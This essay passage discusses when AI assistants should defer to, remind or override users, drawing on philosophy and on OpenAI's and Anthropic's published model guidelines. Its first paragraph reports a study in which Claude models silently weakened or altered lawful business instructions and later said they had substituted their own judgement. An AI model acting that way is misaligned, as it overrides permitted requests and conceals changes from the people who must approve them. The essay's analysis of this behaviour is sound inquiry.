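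AI models already change what people ask for without telling them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 language models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered the instructions without flagging it. Two Claude models did so for 36% of the prompts, compared with 6% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude replied in 49 cases that it had substituted its own judgement. AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells its own models to businesses, so someone else should ideally repeat the test. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but a manager who doesn't know that a contract has changed can't object, and may sign terms she didn't ask for.

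Berlin's warning is a strong argument against overriding people secretly or on the basis of a guess. It is a weaker argument against an assistant that acts on something Ruth has said, tells her what it is doing and lets her reverse it with one tap.

Insisting that people decide for themselves can be paternalistic too. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein argues that people often have good reasons to leave a decision to someone else. They may be busy, know too little or find the decision painful, and forcing them to choose overrides a choice they have already made. The patient fits this description. If the AI answered his request with self-reflection exercises, it would be putting its own ideal of an independent patient above his considered wish.

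In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) is much more worried about handing decisions over. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and always acts in their interests, and compares it to a conservator, who makes decisions for someone unable to make them in her own interest. People could either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit. The more they submitted, the less able they would be to decide anything. Krook holds that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy, and gives the example of slave owners who defended slavery by saying their slaves were happy.

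The comparison to slaves doesn't suit the patient, who, unlike them, is choosing to give up one decision and can take it back until the operation begins. Krook's worry about lost skills applies better to the driver, who never decided to give up finding his own way. He gave it up gradually, and no single trip was important enough to make him think about it.

Some steering is unavoidable. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this in 2003 with a cafeteria, which has to put some food at the front of the counter. Ruth's app also has to open with something, so a developer who leaves the draft there because "users can decide for themselves" is still influencing what they decide.

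This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company can avoid influencing people by doing nothing. But the fact that some default must exist doesn't show that a company may conceal it or make it hard to change. And if Ruth asks for a draft and the assistant refuses, the assistant is doing much more than setting a default.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to meet the standards of its role, and they treat both of Ruth's preferences as information it needs to do that well. They point out that much existing training already relies on such standards, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would want it for themselves.

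A good assistant, on this account, doesn't assume that what someone wants in one context carries over to another. It can put a person's values ahead of her immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and it might refuse to take part in direct harm.

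Unlike the others, this approach can explain why a tutoring system provided by the student's school shouldn't write her essay even when her choice and her considered preference agree. Suppose she thinks it over and concludes that the course is a waste of time and she would rather have her evening. The mark is still supposed to show other people what she can do, so how she gets it matters to them too. A general-purpose chatbot has a less definite role, and often can't tell whether a request for an essay on the Corn Laws comes from a student or from someone who is just curious about them.

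When the people affected can't negotiate these standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could follow the norms those people would hypothetically agree on. This is much easier than actual negotiation, but it raises Berlin's problem again, since a developer could claim that people would have agreed to almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that failing to agree does little harm when one person's AI barely affects anyone else, because each person can have an assistant that suits them. The driver's app roughly fits this case. Norms for its role can require safe directions but may not determine whether it should help him learn the streets.

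When a choice is hard because the options can't easily be compared, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best. But the patient is well informed and doesn't want the assistant to be neutral.

What the AI should do depends largely on why the choice is hard. If one option is medically better for someone in his condition, the AI can recommend it. If the answer depends on whether he would find the side effects of surgery worse than the worry of living with a tumour, medical knowledge isn't enough. The AI could ask him a few questions about what he dreads most, make a recommendation based on his answers, and leave his doctor to check it. He wouldn't have to make the decision himself, but it would still reflect his values.

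### Doing what people ask and pointing out the conflict

The remaining option is for Ruth's assistant to write the draft and mention, in a line above it, that she had wanted to write to this friend herself. She can then send the draft, change it or start again.

The main advantage is that wrong guesses do little damage. If the assistant withholds a draft because it has misjudged what Ruth wants, her friend may go without an answer. If it gives her an unnecessary reminder, she loses two seconds. We can make a rough rule of this. A reminder is worth giving when

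chance that it improves her choice × size of the improvement > annoyance of reading it.

Suppose a reminder causes Ruth 0.1 of annoyance, and a message to her friend would be better by 3 if she wrote it herself. If there is a 30% chance that the reminder will lead her to do so, its expected benefit is 0.9, so it is well worth giving. For a message about a dentist's appointment, with a 1% chance of an improvement of 1, the expected benefit is only 0.01, so the assistant should keep quiet. If Ruth has ignored twenty reminders about her friend, the chance that the next one will work may be only 2%, which lowers the expected benefit to 0.06. The assistant should then stop reminding her and perhaps ask once whether she wants to change the setting.

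The size of the improvement depends partly on the stakes and on whether the decision can be reversed. A wrong turn delays the driver by a few minutes, but the patient can't undo an operation, so even a small chance that he has misunderstood something justifies another question. The rule fails for harms that build up slowly. One trip with directions barely affects the driver's knowledge of the city, so a reminder on any particular trip would never be worth the annoyance, but over a thousand trips he may lose a skill he cares about. An app should therefore raise the habit itself from time to time. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues, now links to a July 2026 announcement of a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude.

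Reminders can steer people as well. Nagaraj notes that a system's design can bias someone's reflection towards the system's priorities, and suggests safeguards such as showing the person a dissenting view. His own small test illustrates the problem. He had two AI agents choose between a practical car and a luxury car, after biasing one agent towards luxury, against its supposed values. General advice in favour of practicality didn't overcome the bias, but asking the agent to reflect on its values and choose again did. However, the agents got this request only if they had picked the luxury car. A person who is asked to think again only when she gives one of two answers will soon work out which answer the system favours. Ruth's assistant should ask whether she is spending too long on her messages as readily as it asks whether she is sending too many drafts.

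When the consequences fall mostly on the person asking, following the instruction and pointing out the conflict seems the best of the four policies. It lets Ruth act on her considered preference without forcing her to. It also works for the patient, provided that the AI accepts his answer when he says he does want it to decide. When Ruth asks for an appointment or a recipe, which involves no value she cares about, the assistant should just do what she asks. The policy isn't enough for the student, because reminding her that she wanted to learn doesn't make up for the harm to her classmates. When other people bear the consequences, the norms of the role have to come first.

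### What the developers have committed to

OpenAI's current policy is close to this. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of it. In March, OpenAI had argued that models shouldn't choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good.

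The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility "and help the user reflect", but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". But according to the same passage, a model that takes instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, will fail people in situations they didn't foresee.

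The passage tells the model to do this "when appropriate" but doesn't specify when that is. An angry email is an easy case, because the feeling is strong and the sender can't take the message back. Ruth's case is harder, because her drafts are friendly and any harm comes from the habit. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the answers to many of the Spec's new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But the driver and the patient are both asking to do less for themselves, and it isn't clear how far a model should encourage them to do more.

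In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, her unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. They also warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

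The constitution contains two standards for reliance that can conflict. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, but Claude should also be wary when it "can reasonably infer that engagement or dependence isn't in their interest". Ruth might endorse her reliance on the drafts even if Claude could foresee that it would leave her unable to write a eulogy and so wasn't in her interest. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and they call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

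The company that makes Ruth's messaging app can also give the AI instructions. If the app runs on Claude, Anthropic calls that company an operator, and Claude should respect its reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. For example, Askell and colleagues think Claude should comply if an operator tells it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if users ask. A messaging company could similarly tell Claude to draft every reply and never comment on users' habits. The passage on reliance doesn't settle whether Claude should go along with that. OpenAI also lets developers direct how its models behave in their apps, within limits OpenAI sets. Whether Ruth ever sees a reminder may therefore depend on a company that benefits when she sends more drafts.
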